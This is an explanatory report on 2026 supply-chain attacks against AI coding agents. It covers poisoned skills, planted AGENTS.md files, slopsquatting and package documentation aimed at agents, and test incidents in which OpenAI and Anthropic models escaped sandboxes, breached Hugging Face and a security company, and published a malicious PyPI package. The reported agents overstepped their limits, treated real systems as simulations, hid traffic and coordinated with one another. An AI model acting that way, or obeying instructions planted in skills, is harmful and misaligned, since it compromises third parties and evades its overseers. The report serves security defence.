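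In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues added one line to a skill for editing presentations, asking the agent to back up the document after any change. The "backup" script uploaded the document to an outside server. Such a request is normal in a manual, and whether it is harmful depends on where the copy goes. An attacker can even leave out the script and describe the wanted result, so that the agent writes the harmful code itself and a scanner that searches the skill for malicious code finds none.

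An attacker doesn't need a software flaw to mislead an agent. Unit 42 points out that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can use the files, command line and logged-in accounts that the agent can already access.

Blocking install scripts offers little protection. According to Li and colleagues, agent software does not run a skill's installer automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill and may run installation commands in that file. They studied ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, which serves the agent OpenClaw. They estimate that about 910 skills had risky installation instructions in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script and running it without reading it. Only about 40 skills had anything similar in their installers.

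### Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh

OpenSourceMalware found that attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and led to malware that stole wallet keys and passwords. All of them used the same server, so one group was probably responsible. Trend Micro describes a related attack on Mac users in which an ordinary-looking SKILL.md listed a "prerequisite" that led to a well-known password stealer.

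Bitdefender, a security company, estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. A single campaign could account for hundreds of listings in such a young registry, so the percentage is a poor guide to the much larger registry of 48,682 skills that existed by March.

A campaign in July 2026 used skills that were harmless when they first appeared. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account that copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an organisation with a similar name. The copied skills were identical to Paperclip's own when they appeared on July 5 on skills.sh, a public skills directory run by the cloud company Vercel.

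On July 11, the attacker added a malicious installation guide to seven of the skill folders. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine npm package. It also instructed agents to fetch a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and similar secrets.

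The main SKILL.md files still described legitimate tasks. Skill authors often divide long instructions into several files so that an agent loads each one only when it needs it, and the attacker used this practice to hide the command. An agent would open the guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Some skills did not contain the command but referred the agent to another that did. Anyone who reviewed only the main file, or reviewed the skills before July 11, would have found nothing wrong.

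The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, although the attacker had released the second through trusted publishing, from a workflow in the attacker's own project. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks and appeared among its trending skills. Zenity Labs noticed them on August 1, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. The packages were probably reported sooner largely because many companies scan every new PyPI package.

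By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put this number in its headline as downloads. It does not measure victims, for several reasons:

- The counter records installs, so one person or automated system can add to it many times.
- Zenity Labs added up the counters of several skills from one repository. Individual skills repeatedly showed close to 300,000, which suggests that many users installed the whole set together and that the total counted them once per skill.
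- Some installs came before July 11, when the instructions were still clean.
- Installing a skill did not run the malware. The agent also had to open the guide and follow it, or run the attacker's version of Paperclip.

Most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the change, since the directory's trending list showed only 46,600 installs across six of the skills on July 11. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials, but it confirmed that the attack worked. Its test agents downloaded the program, which then collected credentials.

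TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages reserving names that Zenity believes attackers were keeping for later use. Removing a skill from the directory does not delete existing copies, so users have to delete those themselves.

### PromptMink: packages described for AI assistants

A package's documentation can lead an agent to install the package in much the same way. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign on npm that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. The attackers published packages for cryptocurrency developers, with detailed descriptions advertising how well the packages did particular jobs.

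These packages offered working functions and contained no malicious code themselves. Most of their many dependencies were popular and genuine, but one or two were malicious packages by the same attackers, disguised as routine tools for checking data. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers could publish the same code under another name and make it a dependency of the clean package, which kept its reputation. They did this on October 7, 2025, the same day npm removed one of the malicious packages.

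On February 28, 2026, somebody added one of these clean packages to openpaw-graveyard, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. GitHub's record listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The package brought in a malicious dependency called @validate-sdk/v2, which searched for files containing settings and secrets and sent them to the attackers. Pezo warns that this could expose the wallets and funds of anyone running the agent.

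Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions. The attackers first disguised their JavaScript code, then packed it into large executable files, and finally rewrote it in Rust, which compiles into files that are harder to inspect. Later versions could copy entire projects and add the attackers' SSH key to a victim's machine. Pezo links the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, based on its targets, servers and methods.

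The attackers seem to have used AI models. One package's documentation still contained a model-generated question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit". The attackers may also have written the documentation for AI readers, but this is less certain. Pezo infers it from the number of packages, the style of their descriptions and two known uses. In January, an AI agent called Zora posted that it had used the same clean package to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed.

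Two cases are too few to support Pezo's further claim that the packages were better at deceiving agents than at deceiving people. There is no count of human developers who installed them. The co-author label on the February change also does not show whether Claude found the package or a person asked for it.

Pezo identifies one advantage of targeting a model. The attacker can run the same model in private and revise the package's description until the model recommends the package. It is much harder to test a deception in advance on the particular developer who will read it.

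### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder on a customer's computer. A coding agent had started its session in that folder and, following the file's instructions, tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents, and it had just blocked the installation.

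OpenAI's coding agent Codex looks for an AGENTS.md file when it starts and follows the instructions in it. This is useful in a project folder, whose contents the developer normally controls. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a planted file containing 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file presented installing function-color as a tool setup step to complete before starting the user's task.

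Unlike a project folder, the Downloads folder is a place where websites can put files. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file there without a click or a request for permission, and that the page's author can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems warn users before opening a downloaded program but treat AGENTS.md as a harmless text file.

The company then tested the whole sequence on isolated machines. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code did so in about half, according to *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026). The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Codex test used the attacker's own file and package, while the Claude Code test used a similar attack. Claude Code traditionally reads CLAUDE.md. Since September it has also read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, so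 one planted file can now reach users of both products, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Some accounts do not clearly separate what happened on the customer's machine from what happened in the tests. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, writes that the file tricked Codex into installing malware. This happened in the tests, but on the customer's machine the monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. In the subtitle of its own post, Forever Security describes attackers dropping instructions "from the Web", but the company could not determine how the file had reached the customer. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that the user might have downloaded the file with something else, or another program might have put it there.

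The risk also depends on how often people start agents in that folder. Forever Security found that at about half of its customers, someone had done this, with more than 1,300 sessions in Claude Code alone. Those customers are companies, so this does not mean that half of developers do it. Cornelißen adds that Forever Security has a product to sell and that nobody has independently checked its numbers.

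Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed. The companies could still change the design, for example by making agents ask the user before following an instruction file in the Downloads folder. For now, users can avoid this attack by starting agents only in folders whose contents they control.

NVIDIA's security testers used Codex to demonstrate that a malicious dependency can also create or change an AGENTS.md file. They acknowledge that the attacker would already be running code on the machine, so the file is mainly a way to influence the agent's later work.

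### Package names that nobody owned

In the cases above, the attacker wrote the misleading text. Models can also produce it by accident, because they sometimes invent package names. Attackers can register these names, a practice security researchers call slopsquatting.

The most widely quoted rate of invented package names comes from a 2024 experiment. As Vaughan (2026) summarises it, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of code, and 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. Vaughan also reports that five different models each invented the same 127 names. The 19.7% is a poor estimate for 2026 because the models have changed and a current coding agent can look up a package before recommending it. The experiment also didn't measure how often anyone tried to install the recommended packages.

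An invented package name can spread without an attacker's help. In October 2025, somebody used an AI model to write a collection of agent skills, two of which referred to an npm package that did not exist, react-codeshift. Other people copied the skills, and the name reached 237 GitHub repositories, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed.

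A test in August 2026 produced stronger evidence that agents install such packages. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to help AI models read their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large companies and technology firms. The llms.txt files on 120 of those domains referred to unregistered packages or web domains.

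The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The researchers identified Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes among the tools responsible for the installs. An attacker in their place could have run malicious code on those machines.

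Some of these names may have been typing errors, or packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned, rather than names invented by models. In either case, the agent trusts the company's documentation and the install command succeeds. Checking that a package exists gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name.

These cases show that the danger is real, but researchers registered the names. The hundreds of reserved names that Zenity found suggest that attackers are interested too, though they do not prove that an attacker has yet stolen anything through a name that a model invented.

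Attackers may also be able to make models invent more package names. Vaughan (2026) describes a May 2026 paper by Hsu, Yu, Huang and Sakuma, who added harmless-looking encouragement to be imaginative and thorough to skill files. This sharply increased the number of nonexistent packages that coding agents recommended. The added text named no package, and only one of the defences the researchers tested caught it.

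### Experiments with malicious skills

Qu and colleagues tested what happens after an agent has loaded a malicious skill. They used an AI model to expand 81 hand-made examples into 1,070 skills, covering 15 categories from a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The harmful part was in sample code or settings templates in the documentation. Agents often copy such examples when they write code for a user, and then run the result.

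The researchers tested the skills on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are agent frameworks, or programs that connect a model to files and tools. They paired these with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in eight combinations. The attacks succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Direct instructions to do something harmful never succeeded against the best-defended combination, so the models were much better at refusing an openly harmful request than at noticing a problem in an example.

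The framework's own restrictions protected some models much more than others. When the researchers removed them, 219 attacks that had failed against one model succeeded, compared with only five against another. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore lose protection even if it keeps every other setting the same.

Scanners that examine the skills without running them detected 90.7% of the attacks. Only 2.5% got past both the scanners and the models' own refusals, but an attacker can publish many versions of a skill and needs only one to succeed. The researchers reported their findings to the makers, who confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

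Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, used skills that contained no code. The skills described the attacker's aim as a compliance rule or routine maintenance that the agent had to carry out, and the agent wrote the necessary program. In an initial comparison, they tested three versions of a skill that stole data. Security tools blocked the version with source code and the version with an explicit command in its text, but passed the version that was only prose, and the agent then leaked the machine's credentials.

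The full experiment used 600 tasks, three frameworks (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and three models. Depending on the combination, the agent leaked all the targeted information in 36% to 62% of cases on average, and ran the attacker's chosen commands in 31% to 64%. Two scanning tools detected up to 99.8% of conventional malicious skills but none of the original prose versions. The researchers then used an automated process to rewrite the skills based on attacks that had failed. The rewritten skills were more successful but also easier to detect, with detection rates of up to 33%.

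These rates are higher than those of Qu and colleagues, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and measures of success. Both also started with the malicious skill already loaded. In practice, the attacker first has to get somebody to install it, and the agent has to choose it for a task. The percentages show how weak the remaining defences were in these tests once the skill was loaded, but they would overstate an average user's chance of suffering an attack.

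Warning a model about attacks gives limited protection. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on a study of misleading setup instructions in which security prompts improved detection only of the danger they named. A warning about lookalike package names, for example, did not help a model notice that the instructions redirected it to a different registry.

### How many flaws an agent can reach

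Skills written in good faith can also be dangerous if they contain mistakes. Li and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and looked for accidental flaws, excluding malicious skills. They screened the collection with automatic tools and reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. They then ran a sample to see which flaws an attacker could exploit by putting text in a web page, email or document that the agent reads.

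Among skills with dependencies that the tools could identify, 49.6% used a version with a publicly known flaw. A headline could turn this into a claim that half of all skills are vulnerable. The researchers' further checks give a different picture:

| Skills on ClawHub | Number |
|---|---|
| All skills in March 2026 | 48,682 |
| Skills whose dependency versions the tools could identify | 3,128 |
| Skills with a known flaw in at least one dependency | 1,555 |
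| Skills that load a flawed package when they run | 627 |
| Skills in which an agent's input can reach the flawed function | 47 |
| Skills in which that flaw is of a kind likely to help an attacker against an agent | 5 |

The 47 skills are 3% of those with a known flaw and about 0.1% of the registry. Most of the others with a known flaw never loaded the flawed package or never called the affected function. Some flaws in the 47 had little practical effect. Fifteen could leak a password only if the user kept it in a particular file, and others could only make a program crash or hang.

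A few skill authors also inflated the count. Li and colleagues found that about 86% of the outdated Python versions pinned exactly in skills came from lists that five authors had copied from their own computers. One author had put the same list into 40 skills. Where a flaw was already public when the author published the skill, a fixed version existed in 98.6% of cases. Pinning kept the old flaws in place, and six months later authors had removed the flawed dependency in only 1.7% of cases, even though they had updated more than half of the affected skills.

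Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer than flaws in their dependencies but much easier to exploit. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by an agent could run as a command or code. In an isolated test environment, they exploited 21 of the 22 flaws of this general kind that they tried, but none of the 14 dependency flaws. They recommend that registries warn authors about flaws in a skill's own code before flaws in its dependencies.

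In the same study, an AI agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of 200 sampled skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line. The command ran before the skill started, so it did not matter whether the skill had a flaw, and the researchers could not confirm a flaw in 56 of the 97 skills. The attacker's text reached a flaw in the skill itself in only ten cases, or 5% of the sample.

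The main weakness was therefore how the agent ran commands. When the researchers left the skills unchanged but replaced the command shell with a tool that passes text to a program without interpreting it, the success rate of these 97 attacks fell from 94.8% to 10.3%. The agent in this test used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so the 48.5% is not a reliable estimate for current agents. The weakness in the shell does not depend on the model's age, although a newer model may refuse more of the attacker's text.

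The study's low figure for dependencies covers only accidental flaws, so skills from strangers can still be dangerous. A check for outdated packages would not have detected the instructions in the cloned Paperclip skills. An attacker who writes a skill can also direct the agent straight to the harmful command, whereas an accidental flaw may sit in a function the agent never runs.

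## Flaws in a package proxy and a dataset loader: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026

Attackers could reach very few of the known flaws in ClawHub's skills. Programs that constantly process outside material are more exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited flaws in two such programs: JFrog's package proxy, Artifactory, and the dataset loader at Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and the models broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems to look for the test's answers.

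### Why a package proxy gets through the barrier

Many organisations cut sensitive machines off from the internet, but software on those machines still needs packages. A package proxy downloads the packages for them. OpenAI set up its research machines this way to let models install packages with less direct access to the internet, and to make the system more reliable by keeping local copies.

The proxy needs internet access, and every isolated machine needs access to the proxy, so a flaw in the proxy's code can break the isolation.

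ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that during this test, which it ran with its models' refusals of cyber tasks reduced, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then searched for solutions to the test. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them.

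A proxy can also deliver harmful software to the machines that use it. In a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, a model got Artifactory to store an altered container image (a packaged application) under a trusted image's name. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have received the altered copy. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, and says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Cursor's marketplace cache posed a similar danger in October.

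The models also used Artifactory to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) warns that an upload credential can give agents a shared memory if they can access it. A machine that only installs packages doesn't need write access to the proxy.

### How a dataset came to run code

Hugging Face shows visitors the first rows of a dataset, so its servers have to open files that strangers upload. A dataset can include settings that specify where the loader finds the data and how it reads it. If the loader applies those settings without enough checks, whoever uploads the dataset can control the machine that processes it.

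Hugging Face's servers had two such weaknesses. One let a dataset refer to files on the machine processing it, so the loader returned the machine's secrets as if they were data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that Hugging Face had restricted which web addresses a dataset could name, but not which local files. The other let text in a dataset's settings run as code. The same kind of mistake let a stranger's comment run as a command in elementary-data's build workflow.

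Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public account, described both weaknesses as ways to run code. The company's later technical timeline corrected this. According to the security company Elastic, the first weakness only exposed files, and the models ran code through the second.

Chizhik (2026) writes in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both weaknesses were in features Hugging Face had added for convenience, and argues that a system processing outside data needs the same controls as a build machine. The comparison is apt because the dataset workers, like the workflows that attackers exploited at Trivy and TanStack, handled strangers' input on machines that also held valuable credentials.

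Hugging Face initially described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and unknown flaws. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, published by it-daily, noted that it was unclear how these accounts fitted together. OpenAI's full report in August explained that the models had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. They used exposed credentials of this kind, together with the loader's flaws, to get into Hugging Face's production systems.

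### What the models reached

From the first processing worker, the models collected cloud credentials and moved to other machines. They ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI's report. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours.

Much of this access came from credentials with excessive permissions. noze describes a shared account that had full control of several clusters because of a setup error, a signing key that let the models create valid identity tokens for themselves, and a key to the company's private network. Once inside, the models did not need a new software flaw to use any of these.

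Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. An employee who helped write the technical timeline told Fortune that the models had run every potentially destructive cloud command in a simulation mode that changes nothing.

Some of the recorded actions took place outside Hugging Face. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the models entered its production systems on July 11. By then they had carried out about 4,900 of the recorded actions, according to the daily totals that noze reproduces. Hugging Face later corrected its description of the duration, saying that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its infrastructure.

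The total also depends on which logs survived. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying it reconstructed the actions from records the agent left on a code sandbox.

Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the models had accessed, all of which held solutions to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Dubach warns against reading that number as the full extent of the intrusion. According to OpenAI's report, the models also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and internal messaging.

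The models also came close to affecting the software that Hugging Face publishes. They used a stolen key to change a private code repository, open a draft pull request and start a build workflow that contacted an outside server. OpenAI says the pull request was closed without being merged or released. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This probably means that none remained, since OpenAI describes a branch that was later deleted.

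Hugging Face verified that its published packages and container images were clean by comparing them with the expected hashes. That check would reveal a replaced file but not one built from altered source code, so the review of the repositories mattered too. OpenAI's models were looking for test answers, but an attacker with the same access who wanted to spread malware might have tried to publish a malicious release.

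### Disclosure and repair

The main dates, all in 2026, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI reports an Artifactory flaw to JFrog |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
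| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its models' role |
| July 27 | JFrog announces the fixed Artifactory release, and Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report |

In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the decisive alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. It connected the breach to its models only when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

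OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to a copy of Artifactory. OpenAI took the copy offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw it had found and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 the models had internet access again. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

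JFrog praises the speed of the repair and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, without saying which event it means. OpenAI's report dates the models' first internet access through an Artifactory flaw to May 26, two months before the public fix. The two-day figure may describe how quickly the companies worked once they understood a problem, but it does not measure how long Artifactory was open to attack.

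### Why self-hosted users waited longer

JFrog offers Artifactory as a cloud service and as software that customers run on their own machines. JFrog updates the cloud service, so cloud customers already had the fixes when it announced them on July 27. Customers that ran their own copy, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version themselves.

JFrog acknowledges that monitoring and updates take more effort and coordination on self-hosted systems. An administrator has to notice the announcement, test the new version and schedule downtime for a service that every build may depend on. Attackers also learn from a published fix that older versions have a flaw. Once the fix was released, the flaw was no longer a zero-day, but it remained on every system whose owner had not yet updated.

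INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that JFrog also fixed that flaw in several older version lines, so some users could update without moving to the newest version. NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), a July 31 notice about the fixes from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, referred readers to OpenAI's statement.

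JFrog applies each new fix to its cloud service, but self-hosted customers have to install it themselves. *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists a security update of November 2 that JFrog had already applied across its cloud service. By then, attackers had been exploiting a different Artifactory flaw since late August.

### Which flaws the models used

A CVE entry is a numbered public record of a software flaw, which administrators use to check whether their systems are affected. The programmer Simon Willison counted eight entries credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for the fixed release, Artifactory 7.161.15 (Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Some of these flaws may have been found during the investigation but not used in the attack. ToolsLib reported on July 29 that nobody had made public which of the eight the models had exploited.

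OpenAI's August report describes several flaws but gives a CVE number for only one of those in Artifactory, CVE-2026-66384. That flaw was behind the altered container image, which had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) has the same publication date as the July fixes, but it lists the flaw as affecting only versions before 7.133.11, whereas the fix for CVE-2026-65925 in that version line came in 7.133.27. JFrog may therefore have fixed CVE-2026-42016 in an earlier release and published its entry later. OpenAI and JFrog both describe the exploited flaws as previously unknown, but without a list matching those flaws to CVE entries, outsiders cannot tell exactly which installations were open to the same attack.

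The severity ratings are also easy to misread. INCIBE rates CVE-2026-65925 and CVE-2026-65924 as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. ToolsLib quotes JFrog's warning that the repaired flaws could together allow a critical attack if the owner had enabled anonymous access, which is off by default. An administrator who prioritized only individually critical flaws might have postponed this update.

Leaving anonymous access off does not remove the flaws either. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), a user with a login could exploit that flaw regardless of the setting. In a build system, every automated job that installs packages may have such a login.

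### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face used language models to sort security alerts from routine noise, and it credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. But noze reports that several monitoring tools had produced alerts during the attack, and that the system did not raise their priority enough for anyone to recognize the full extent of the attack while it was happening. Most of the activity fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

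Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

The intruding models had encoded much of their traffic, which made ordinary searches unreliable. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the models had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encoding. A full list matters for recovery because a company can replace only the credentials it knows an intruder has.

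### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models on their providers' servers, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. To explain what an attack did, an investigator has to submit its commands and malicious code, and an attacker asking for help would submit much the same material. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

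The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Stack notes that the model comes from China. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so no outside provider could block the work, and the attack data and stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face's defenders were at a disadvantage because they were using a commercial product with its full safeguards, while OpenAI had deliberately reduced the attacking models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against such safeguards, which also obstruct real attackers. It advises organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

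A provider can also relax the limits for defenders it has checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity work after the intrusion. Such access helps most when an organisation joins before an attack, since applying during one takes time. A smaller company may find joining a programme like this more practical than running a large model on its own hardware.

### A new kind of attacker, or a fast one

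OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and the full report describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour independently, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents shared discoveries, so one could continue where another had stopped. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the episode changed how researchers and executives think about safety.

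Security practitioners recognised most of the intruder's route. Untrusted data reached a program that handled it unsafely, and the intruder then used stolen credentials to move through the network. noze concludes that badly configured accounts did more to make the incident serious than the unknown flaws did. Elastic, which sells detection rules, says its existing rules cover the behaviour involved, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it, as Hugging Face found.

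Both descriptions fit the evidence, since one is about who attacked and the other is about how they got through. According to Willison, the Hugging Face team believes a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly. In the team's words, "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

It is less certain how soon other attackers could do the same. Hugging Face argues that AI tools lower the cost of a long campaign, but JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing on AI chips, which few criminals could afford. But repeating an attack takes less work than discovering it. After one agent worked out how to exploit the dataset loader, others reproduced the technique. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

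Organisations can correct excessive permissions now. The faulty setting on Hugging Face's shared account was years old, according to noze, and OpenAI's models found it on the day they entered the company's production systems.

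## Packages published by AI agents: the PyPI and RubyGems cases, 2026

After OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems and led to the breach of a security company. In September, three researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had made more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, the Ruby registry.

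### A package name that nobody had registered

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments.

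In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found what appeared to be a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it and run its code. Attackers can exploit package names that AI models invent in the same way, but this name came from a document in the exercise.

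Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number, then tried several ways to get money to pay for one. When these failed, it found a free email provider that worked, opened the account and uploaded a package containing hidden malicious code.

Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, although it did have internet access. Claude took PyPI to be part of the exercise, but anyone could install the package.

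### How a malware scanner became the victim

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. The count of 15 systems measures harm better than the download counts in the LiteLLM case because it includes only machines that ran the code.

One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which routinely installed Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code ran on the scanner and sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up. Claude then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems.

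Some scanners only read a package's files, but attackers can evade them by disguising their code or making it download the harmful part later. Other scanners therefore install the package and watch what it does. They deliberately run any malware it contains, which is safe only if the machine holds no useful secrets and cannot reach important systems. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

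Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, describes how StepSecurity, which also analyses malicious packages, tries to avoid this:

- Each package runs in a new, isolated environment, which the company destroys afterwards.
- The environment contains no production secrets, customer data or tokens for the company's own systems.
- A monitoring program records every network connection, process and file that the package uses.

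StepSecurity sells the monitoring program, but the first two precautions do not depend on it. According to Sharma, Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the company in the report.

Claude did not target the security company or know it existed. Companies that scan PyPI look for new packages regardless of name, so any new upload can reach their machines. The missing name was central to Claude's plan, but the name probably made no difference to the breach, because the scanner might well have installed the same package under another one. Other scanners may account for some of the remaining 14 systems. Anthropic mentions "automated scanners" installing the package but does not say who owned those systems.

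Attackers had also used a scanner to get into LiteLLM, but they had done so by replacing the scanner's own code. In this case, the scanner was genuine and the package it was inspecting caused the damage.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which left the test machines connected. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, could have revealed the mistake. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information.

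The tests ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic uses for its public models. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Claude had still received its normal safety training.

The false prompt explains only part of what Claude did. Early in the run, Claude considered that the registry might be real and wrote that publishing the package would then be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It decided that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its internet connections, although they were genuine, and because it thought the systems' 2026 date showed that the environment was staged.

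Claude never revisited that conclusion. When scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise. An agent's belief that it is in a test therefore does little to protect outsiders, because the agent can explain away evidence that the test has reached them.

Anthropic describes the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also accepts that the lengths Claude went to in publishing the package "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever Claude believed, and says it will focus more training on this. These judgments are compatible, since the package would have stayed off PyPI if either the network had been closed or the model had stopped when the exercise seemed to require a real phone number and real money.

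In one of the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but continued its attack. In the other, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

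Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It notified the three organisations on July 27. By the time it published its report, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

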